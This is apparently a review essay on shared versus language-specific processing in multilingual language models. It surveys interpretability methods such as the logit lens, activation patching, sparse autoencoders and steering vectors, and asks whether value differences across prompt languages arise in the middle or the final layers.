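# Shared and language-specific processing in multilingual language models, and what it implies about values that change with the prompt language

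## How a multilingual model processes text, and what is in dispute

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that takes in and produces text in many languages. Most large ones learned mainly from English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. The corpus was so large that the Chinese portion still came to about 2.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Llama-2 can translate into Chinese and complete Chinese sentences. Researchers only partly understand how one network handles many languages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" work side by side, each for its own language, or whether all the languages share a common core.

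The same model often gives a different moral, political or cultural answer when someone asks in another language. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give the case of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she first takes a paternity test. When a model gets the story in English, its answer condemns the parents' ultimatum, but when the same model gets a standard Chinese translation, its answer supports them. This difference is puzzling if the same internal processing produces the judgment in both languages, and finding where it arises requires knowing what happens between the prompt and the answer.

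### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Words in some languages tend to need more tokens than words in others. Among the everyday words that Wendler and colleagues used in their tests, 55 percent of the French ones fit in a single token, but only 13 percent of the Russian ones did. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

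These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Its attention heads each calculate how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and copy over a transformed piece of the relevant ones. They have no access to later tokens. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as a pair of weight vectors. One detects a pattern in the incoming vector, and the other is what the neuron contributes when it finds that pattern.

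Each layer adds its results to the vector that came in. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $j$, then

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ stands for everything that the attention heads and neurons of layer $j$ compute from this token and the ones before it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at the top is just the original embedding plus the sum of what all the layers added. This is why it makes sense to ask which layer put a given piece of information there. To compare models of different sizes, one divides a layer's number by the number of layers, which gives its relative depth: layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both sit at 0.5.

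After the last layer $m$, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $U$. The result, $z = U h_i^{(m)}$, holds one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. One vector therefore has to determine both the content and the language of the next word. When a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit", the highest score has to go to a French word that means "large". The formulas above don't specify whether the model combines content and language in early or late layers.

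### Tools for reading and changing internal states

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches these methods to newcomers, divides them into those that read a model's internal state and those that change it. Reading a state shows what information it carries, but researchers have to change the state to find out whether the model uses that information.

The logit lens applies the unembedding and the softmax to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the words that the model would predict there. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and no translation. The final layer ranked the correct Chinese word, 花, first, but several layers earlier the top word was the English "flower". They use such results to estimate a latent language, the language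 that an intermediate state seems closest to, by comparing the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English counterpart.

The lens picks up only the part of a vector that bears on the next word, which leaves out much of the vector in the middle layers of Llama-2. The part it misses can hold context, or the language the answer should be in, and later layers can still use it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and warns that different layers may encode the same thing in different ways. It proposes the tuned lens, which adds a learned translation step at each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues decided against using it because a step that learns to predict the final Chinese word would learn to turn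 an English-looking state into Chinese, and so would erase the signs of English they were looking for.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the vector at one layer and position. The experimenter then runs it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with the saved vector in place of the original. If the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied vector was enough to change the answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model represents the information that differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of prompts determines which information the experiment locates. Using a source prompt about the Louvre shows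 where the model represents the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where it represents the language, though the machinery for recalling the fact may be the same in both languages. This makes the method convenient for studying multilingual models, since the experimenter can change the language and hold the content fixed, or the reverse.

The direction of the copying matters too. Copying a vector from a working run into a broken one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original vector was necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if a later component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer. Some models also have backup components that become active when the main one fails, which makes the main one look less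 important than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and the method for breaking the run can change the findings.

Another limit of patching is that it finds only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each one leads. Patching does not detect the components that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing both times. Similarly, patching between the English and Chinese versions of a moral dilemma would reveal nothing about any part of the judgment that treats the two versions alike.

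Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons as a direction in the vector space. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to recover these directions. It learns a large dictionary of directions $f_k$ and rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum

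$$h \approx \sum_k a_k f_k$$

in which nearly all the weights $a_k$ are zero. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. A transcoder does something similar for the computation inside the MLP layers, which lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built one with 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature that is active on a passage and on its French and Chinese translations is a candidate for a shared representation, an internal state or feature that stands for the same content whatever the language. A feature that matters for French and little else is a language-specific component, a term that also covers neurons and attention heads of that kind.

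How far to trust such dictionaries is less clear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about two thirds of the variance, which would normally be considered fairly good, but recovered almost none of the true features; one found 3 out of 3,200. When some features were more common than others, the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most frequent ones, so they may miss features specific to small languages or rarely discussed moral ideas. Lindsey and colleagues report that their own method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it takes the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them.

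A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to push behaviour one way. The common recipe takes two sets of prompts, $D^+$ and $D^-$, that differ in the property of interest, and subtracts the mean states:

$$v^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(j)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(j)}(x)$$

During a later run, the experimenter replaces $h^{(j)}$ with $h^{(j)} + \alpha v^{(j)}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, built vectors of this kind from questions with and without a statement of where the user lives. The averaging cancels much of what is specific to single prompts. An older method, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also describes, lacks this advantage because it computes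 the vector from only one pair of prompts.

Successful steering shows that a direction can drive a behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction when it isn't being steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeds more often when the differences within individual pairs point the same way and the two sets separate cleanly along the resulting direction. Even successful steering may have side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reviews evidence that steering can reduce the model's general ability, and that the change in behaviour may not be specific to the intended concept.

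### What the early multilingual encoders suggested

The idea of a shared core is older than today's chatbots. In 2018 Google released multilingual BERT, which was trained on separate bodies of text in 104 languages. It is an encoder, so it turns text into vectors for use in other tasks and does not write replies. Researchers trained it further on a task with labelled examples in one language, usually English, and then tested it in another. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that this worked even between languages with different scripts. It worked best between similar languages, and some pairs showed systematic weaknesses. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested the model on five tasks and 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published methods for such transfer. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot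 Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) notes that this was surprising because nothing in the training explicitly matched up the languages. It also cites evidence that the vectors kept information about which language the text was in. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) distinguished between the network's lower layers, which align the languages, and its upper layers, which do the task in much the same way for all of them.

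### The three-stage picture

Unlike an encoder, which can stop once it has reached a shared state, a model that generates text must then convert that state into a particular language. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, gave two models questions in various non-English languages, converted the state at each layer into tokens, and counted how many were English. The early layers produced mostly non-English tokens, the middle layers mostly English ones, and the last layers mostly non-English ones again. Based on this pattern, they proposed that the model first interprets the question, then solves the task in English while drawing on multilingual knowledge, and finally generates an answer in the original language.

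Wendler and colleagues describe a similar outline but interpret the middle layers differently, as working with concepts that merely lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) gives English a larger role and places the key decisions in a space heavily shaped by English. Studies of model features show the same general pattern. Lindsey and colleagues found that the first and last layers are highly language-specific and the middle layers more shared. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes three similar phases in a small Llama model, including on prompts such as "The best dish is". In all these accounts, the model maps text into a shared space, processes it there, and then converts the result into a particular language.

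The idea that multilingual models process different languages in a shared form in their middle layers is best treated as a hypothesis. It combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that translations of the same sentence produce similar states in the middle layers. The second is that the model uses those similar states in its computation. The third, which people often assume without noticing, is that the middle layers no longer contain information about which language the text is in. The third claim looks wrong, at least for small models. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, compared parallel Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. At layer 8, at least 98 percent of the sentences in each language were still closest to the average for that language.

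Martins and Dunn take this as a challenge to any strict separation between shared and language-specific layers, which seems right, but it is compatible with a weaker separation. A vector with 2,048 numbers has room for both the content of a sentence and a marker of its language, and a model that kept no information about the language could hardly reply in the right one. So calling a layer "shared" can't mean that it carries no information about the language. If the marker is present in the middle layers, nothing in the architecture prevents a judgment that forms there from depending on it.

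### Two accounts of why the answers differ

On the late-output account, the model forms one judgment for all languages, and the value differences arise in the last layers, as it turns that judgment into words. In the paternity-test case, the middle layers would encode the same judgment of the parents whichever language the story was in, and later processing would shift the Chinese answer in their favour. On the core-difference account, the judgment formed in the middle layers already differs with the language. The Chinese story would produce a judgment that favours the parents well before the model starts to form the Chinese words for its verdict. Li and colleagues associate the English verdict with equality and the Chinese one with loyalty, but either account could explain this difference.

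Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) set out nearly the same alternatives in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, after comparing what two commercial models wrote about social groups in English and in Swahili. They add that developers would have to align the model separately for each language if the difference between languages lies in the representations, but that corrections near the output might be enough if it lies in the decoding.

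Early evidence is mixed. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found that culturally stereotyped predictions increase sharply in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the late-output account. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng found that predictions for English and Swahili prompts diverge gradually through the layers of a small Qwen model, and they tentatively favour separate representations. Neither result can settle the question, because both come from projecting intermediate states onto the vocabulary. A judgment may exist for several layers before it shows up as a word, and English and Swahili prompts lead to different words even when the judgment is the same.

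Researchers also disagree about how much a model's values change with the prompt language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports little sign of a common value structure across languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts on Hofstede's dimensions, a set of scales for describing national cultures, and found no significant difference for most dimensions and models.

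A late difference can become a core difference within a single reply when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model runs through all its layers once for every token, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If a slight preference in the last layers changes one word in the second sentence of the reasoning, the middle layers are working from that word by the third sentence. "Late" and "core" are therefore clearly defined only within one pass through the layers, from a given text to the next token. So Li and colleagues separate the prompt language from the reasoning language, in which the model writes out its deliberation, and test mixed cases such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. They do not claim to observe the internal computation.

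## Evidence that the middle layers use the same representations in many languages

The most convincing evidence for shared processing comes from experiments in which researchers move an internal state from a run in one language into a run in another and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. It mostly does for simple word relations, nouns and some points of grammar. The results are more mixed for mathematical reasoning, and none of these experiments tested moral judgments.

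### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the features that led to each answer and found roughly the same sequence in all three languages. Some features respond to smallness and others to the request for an opposite, whatever the language. The features for opposites change what the attention heads attend to, which activates features for largeness. Other features track the language of the text, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French. Near the end of the model, the two lines of processing combine to favour the word for "large" in the right language.

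The sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence in every language to stay in the simplified graphs of the computation. So even on this easy task, a feature can be active in two languages but matter more in one.

The graphs describe a substitute model built from transcoder features, so the researchers checked them by intervening on Claude itself. They treated the computation as having three parts, which they tried to change one at a time:

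- **The operation.** In the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, they suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The operand.** At the word "small" itself, they replaced early features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Claude gave the opposite of "hot", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one.
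- **The output language.** In the first few layers, at the last token, they replaced the features that detect the language of the text with those for another language. Claude gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two results are the important ones for shared processing, because features found in English did the right job in French and Chinese.

However, the synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activity. The answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their activity on a real synonym prompt, and the researchers set them to six times. The transcoder may have captured only part of the mechanism, so that the rest still favoured an opposite. Lindsey and colleagues say their method can't capture the step from opposites to largeness, because that step works through attention. Still, the threshold was about the same in all three languages. If the synonym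 features had mainly served English, I would expect French and Chinese to need a stronger intervention.

### Measuring the overlap on ordinary text

Three prompts about one word pair can't show how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of active features for a paragraph and its translation at one layer, then

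$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

A score of 1 means that exactly the same features were active in both texts. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also calculated the score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Using this comparison, they found that the middle layers share more features between languages than the first and last layers do.

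Anthropic ran the same test on a smaller model and reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of features between languages. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These pairs don't share a writing system, so common spellings are unlikely to explain it. This suggests that sharing grows with scale, but the comparison covers only two models.

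Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap score rises with the length of the text. This could be an artefact, since a longer text gives irrelevant features more chances to become active in both versions, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads. To test this, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences usually overlapped more, even though they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Both results support the second explanation, though Jermyn and Gurnee describe them as preliminary. If they are right, experiments on isolated words may understate how much a model's representations are shared across languages when it reads a whole story.

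The overlap score has a more basic weakness for questions about values. It counts which features are active but ignores how strongly they are active and how they affect later processing. A story about parents and a paternity test would activate features for parents, pregnancy and money in any language. Versions in two languages could therefore overlap almost completely even if a few other features led the model to a different verdict in each.

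### Changing the concept without changing the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it will be expressed in. They worked mainly with the smallest Llama-2 model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a new word to translate. In a typical case, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the target prompt.

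In their first experiment they copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the target run, one layer at a time. The results depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the copy had no effect, and the model gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- From about layer 16 on, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

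The model answers with the Italian word for "lemon" because, by layer 12, the copied vector already contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept "book". The later layers of the target run then take the concept "lemon" from the unaltered French word earlier in the prompt. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later. That order may be particular to translation, since they mention parallel work on recalling facts that found the opposite order.

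The fact that the concept and the language appear at different layers doesn't prove that they are independent. The model might represent only "book as a German word", never "book" on its own, and convert that to Italian with a mechanism specific to those two languages. It would then need a separate mechanism for every pair of languages. If concepts are independent of language, it needs only one decoding procedure for each output language.

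To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the last token to the word being translated, and replaced the vectors there at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". The concept had changed and the output language had not. Either view allows this result, so they added a further step and averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and five different output languages. Suppose that the vector for a concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. The average over $k$ languages is then

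$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in, averaging vectors from prompts in different languages should preserve the concept and weaken the language-specific parts. If concept and language are entangled, the model shouldn't be able to translate the average. In the experiment, the averaged vector made the correct Chinese word more probable than a vector from a single prompt did. Averaging over different sets of examples with the languages held fixed brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages.

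The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya 23, which Cohere built to be multilingual. They also had models define the averaged concept. On an automatic measure of similarity to dictionary definitions, these definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those for a word given in the ordinary way.

I think this is the strongest evidence that the models use a shared representation of simple concepts. But the concepts were things like books and lemons, for which most languages have a close equivalent. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that they did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also suggest, but do not test, that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared concept space.

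Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the method to 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "poverty", in EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored whole words rather than first tokens, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token. For most language pairs, patching in an average over other languages gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones. The gains were largest for output in English, smaller for Chinese and smaller still for Russian, so the model does not connect every language to the shared space equally well.

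Native speakers then looked at the outputs and found that some of the gains came from removing an ambiguity that existed in only one language, rather than from better translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The unpatched model sometimes translated it as "avocado", while the averaged vector produced "attorney", because the other languages have separate words for the two. The model left the French "tour" as "tour" without the patch and gave "tower" with it. In Spanish, the patch changed the translation of "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow".

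This doesn't undermine the case for a shared representation, since the model could still use the average. But averaging over languages discards what any one of them adds to the meaning they share. If the Chinese word for "family" brings in an expectation of loyalty that the English word lacks, for example, an experiment of this kind could find a well-formed shared concept of family and never detect the difference.

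### From single words to sentences

With longer texts, it is harder to know what a patch has transferred. If a state from a successful translation improves a failing one, it may have supplied the sentence's meaning or only a general push towards answering in the right language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, designed controls to separate these possibilities. They found sentences that a model translates well from one language but badly from another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the last-token vector from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they copied vectors from good runs on different sentences, and an average over all the good runs.

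In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, a vector from the matching sentence had little advantage over the others until layer 17. There it improved the translation by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale of character overlap, while a vector from the wrong sentence made it 2.4 points worse. The gain is small, but the drop caused by the wrong sentence shows that the vector carries content. In other language pairs, patching had a much bigger effect at layer 16, where it switched the output to English. A control vector from the wrong sentence produced that switch just as well, so the switch is not evidence that patching transferred meaning.

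The jump was clearer in reading comprehension. Qian and Scherrer took multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching with the matching question gave 22 percent accuracy in the second language at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Patching with a different question gave 26 percent, about the same as guessing. They take this as evidence that content starts to transfer at the same depth in both tasks, and that seems right. It is weaker evidence that the passage has a shared representation. The model only had to produce the letter of an option, and "B" is the same in every language, so the vector at layer 17 may contain little more than the letter.

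### Shared grammar

Grammar is useful for testing shared processing because languages express the same category with very different forms. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and similar categories in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on text that was over 90 percent English, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23. For each category and language, they trained a simple classifier on the model's middle layer to detect, for example, whether a French sentence contains a plural. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

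Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. To see how much the classifiers depended on the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues deleted every feature that appeared in the top set of at least two languages. In Llama, average accuracy fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent, so a fairly small set accounts for most of the drop. Llama and Aya had similar amounts of overlap, despite their different training. *Beyond Linear Concepts*, discussed below, finds that training does matter in extreme cases, while *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports shared representations even in models trained without a dominant language.

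The 50 percent figure may be too high, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on mostly English text. Autoencoders tend to favour frequent features, so theirs are more likely to miss language-specific features than shared ones. The researchers did check that the autoencoders could also reconstruct text in other languages.

A classifier can also depend on a feature that the model itself hardly uses, so Brinkmann and colleagues altered single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn present tense into past or singular into plural, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. But some categories required changing more than one feature, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, often to levels that never occur naturally. Sometimes the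 output turned into nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on what the model wrote.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided autoencoders and searched directly for a direction that controls the output. They studied three constructions in fifteen languages, though not every construction exists in every language:

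- agreement between subject and verb ("the man near the cabinet is", "the men near the cabinet are");
- the gender of a pronoun that refers back to a name ("Mary lied because she");
- sentences in which a question word stands in for a missing object ("I know what she saw").

Their method takes two sentences that differ in one respect, such as a singular and a plural subject. Let $b$ be the internal state for the first sentence and $s$ the state for the second. A training procedure looks for a direction $a$, of length 1, such that the replacement

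$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

makes the model continue the first sentence as if it were the second. The formula changes the state along $a$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. After learning a direction from English sentences, the researchers could apply it to Italian ones and see whether the model switched from "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are").

In all four models (1 to 3.4 billion parameters), directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than the controls did. One control applied the direction for one construction to a different construction. Another kept the same contexts but paired them with unrelated words, to check that the direction did not simply make any one word more likely than another.

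Directions transferred better between languages with similar syntax, and this held for all three constructions and at every sentence position the researchers examined. Language families alone did not explain these differences well. Some languages were hubs, meaning that directions transferred well both to and from them, and these tended to be the languages most similar to the rest of the sample. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data has little effect. I would be more cautious, because that analysis covers one model and between 7 and 13 languages, and the correlation with training data was quite strong for pronoun gender (0.72).

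Graded transfer suggests that languages share representations to different degrees, rather than all using a single core equally. The evidence is mixed on whether scale removes these differences. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on a smaller related model most for languages with different scripts, but Boguraev and colleagues found that distance between languages mattered slightly more in their larger models, at least for some positions. Their models are all small, so this result may not hold for current ones.

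A shared direction is also only part of a mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues point out that English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic has a separate form for two. A model could use the same direction for number in both languages but apply different rules to it. Similarly, it could use the same features for loyalty or equality in both languages but weigh them differently in each.

### Similar geometry without interchangeable function

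Many claims about shared representations are based on geometric similarity, which is commonly measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how a set of items is arranged in two spaces. It is high if the math problems that a model places near one another in French are also near one another in Chinese. But it can be high even when the later layers could not use the French states in place of the Chinese ones, because it does not measure how those layers use the states.

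*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) illustrates, within one language, that similar internal states can produce different predictions. Its experiments swapped internal states between different contexts of the same word, in models as large as Qwen2.5-32B. States in the final layers looked similar, but swapping them changed the predictions almost completely.

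In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models solve grade-school math problems, with written reasoning, in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, and trained two autoencoders at each layer. The ordinary one learned only to reconstruct the model's states. The "geometry-invariant" one also learned to give similar features to all the reasoning about the same problem, whatever the language.

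They then tested whether the shared features are interchangeable. They took the features that were active in both languages for the same problem, replaced their values in one language with the values from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. If the features are interchangeable, the prediction should barely change. They subtracted the effect of the same swap within one language, then divided by the number of features swapped. They wanted to know whether the autoencoder with more similar geometry would also find features that changed the prediction less when swapped.

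| Model | Features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average gain in CKA from the geometry-invariant one | Layers where its features were safer to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Geometric similarity increased in every model, but function improved consistently only in the two Qwen models. Llama's geometric similarity increased the most, but its function improved at fewer than half of its layers, mostly the deepest. In Gemma, swapping the features became more disruptive at every layer.

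The last column compares two autoencoders for the same model, so Gemma's zero does not mean that its languages are the least interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang think that the ordinary autoencoder had already captured whatever Gemma's languages share. But their detailed results give another reason to doubt that those languages are interchangeable. Even with the ordinary autoencoder, where around 90 percent of features were shared, swapping the features' values changed Gemma's most likely next token in 18 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the layer. In Llama the figure was 9 to 18 percent, but the two ranges aren't directly comparable because the Gemma swap replaced more than a hundred features and the Llama swap only about seven. The Gemma result does show that two languages can activate nearly the same features at values that can't be swapped without changing some of the model's predictions.

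As a control, Bogdanov and Huang swapped in features from a completely different math problem. At the Gemma layer they checked, this was about as disruptive as using features from the same problem in another language. Much of the 90 percent therefore seems to consist of general features that are active whatever the problem is. But across all models and both autoencoders, features from the correct problem caused less disruption than features from a different problem or scrambled values in 25 of 28 comparisons, so some of the sharing is specific to the content. Among the features that languages shared most consistently, they found markers for the end of a sentence, for steps in the reasoning and for phrases that introduce the answer. The strongest ones appeared where the reasoning turns into an answer, and fewer appeared in the middle of the calculation.

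The sample is too limited to support strong conclusions about differences between the models. All five models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, the Llama and Phi results rest on about 60 problems each, and the researchers sampled only one solution per problem in each language. I would not conclude that Llama models in general process languages separately, especially since Dumas and colleagues and Brinkmann and colleagues found usable shared representations in other Llama models. Still, a high similarity score is not enough to show that a model does the same thing in two languages.

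The objection applies fully to the overlap scores for Claude, which only count active features. It applies much less to the swaps on "small", the patched translations and the grammatical directions, because in those cases a state from one language produced the correct behaviour in another.

Geometric evidence also conflicts on where the sharing happens. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange color terms in different languages. The arrangements were most alike at the start, with an average CKA between 0.61 and 0.71, and this fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. Llama and Mistral models kept more of the similarity than Gemma and Qwen models. These results don't fit the view that representations of different languages start apart, converge in the middle layers and separate again.

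Part of the conflict may come from measuring the whole residual stream, which carries language-specific information forward from the early layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) tried to remove what each layer inherits and compare only what it newly computes. For English–Romanian and English–Polish sentence pairs in two 7-billion-parameter models, this made the languages look more alike at most layers. That result is consistent with middle layers that process shared content while still carrying a marker of the language. Nobody seems to have repeated the color experiment this way, so this is still only a possible explanation for the conflict.

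### Larger and newer models

There is little published evidence on the strongest current models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and later experiments that intervene on models mostly use small open models. The largest model in the 2026 studies above that test sharing between languages is Qwen3.5-9B. Qian and Scherrer repeated their patching on it and found the same order of stages as in Gemma.

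Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) at Anthropic, in *Circuits Updates*, found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to mentions of eyes in prose in several languages and to the symbols that represent eyes in faces drawn with keyboard characters or code. They found similar features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and larger model. Strengthening or weakening such features changed what the model drew. For example, Sonnet 4.5 drew a frown when they weakened a "smile" feature. These examples suggest that the middle layers of larger models still contain representations that don't depend on the form of the text, but they are preliminary and concern concrete objects. The researchers did not measure how much Sonnet 4.5 shares between languages.

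Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which offers another way to check whether languages share processing. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If a layer processes two languages the same way, its router should pick the same experts for both. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that routers pick the same experts across languages mainly in the middle layers, and different ones in the early and late layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic.

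Picking the same expert is only a correlation, but *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* also tested the effect of pushing the router towards middle-layer experts that are often active on the same task in English. This improved performance in other languages, while the same kind of push outside the middle layers made performance worse. This is good evidence that the middle-layer experts are useful in many languages. It doesn't show whether their processing is neutral between languages or organised around English, which Lindsey and colleagues found to be Claude's default output language.

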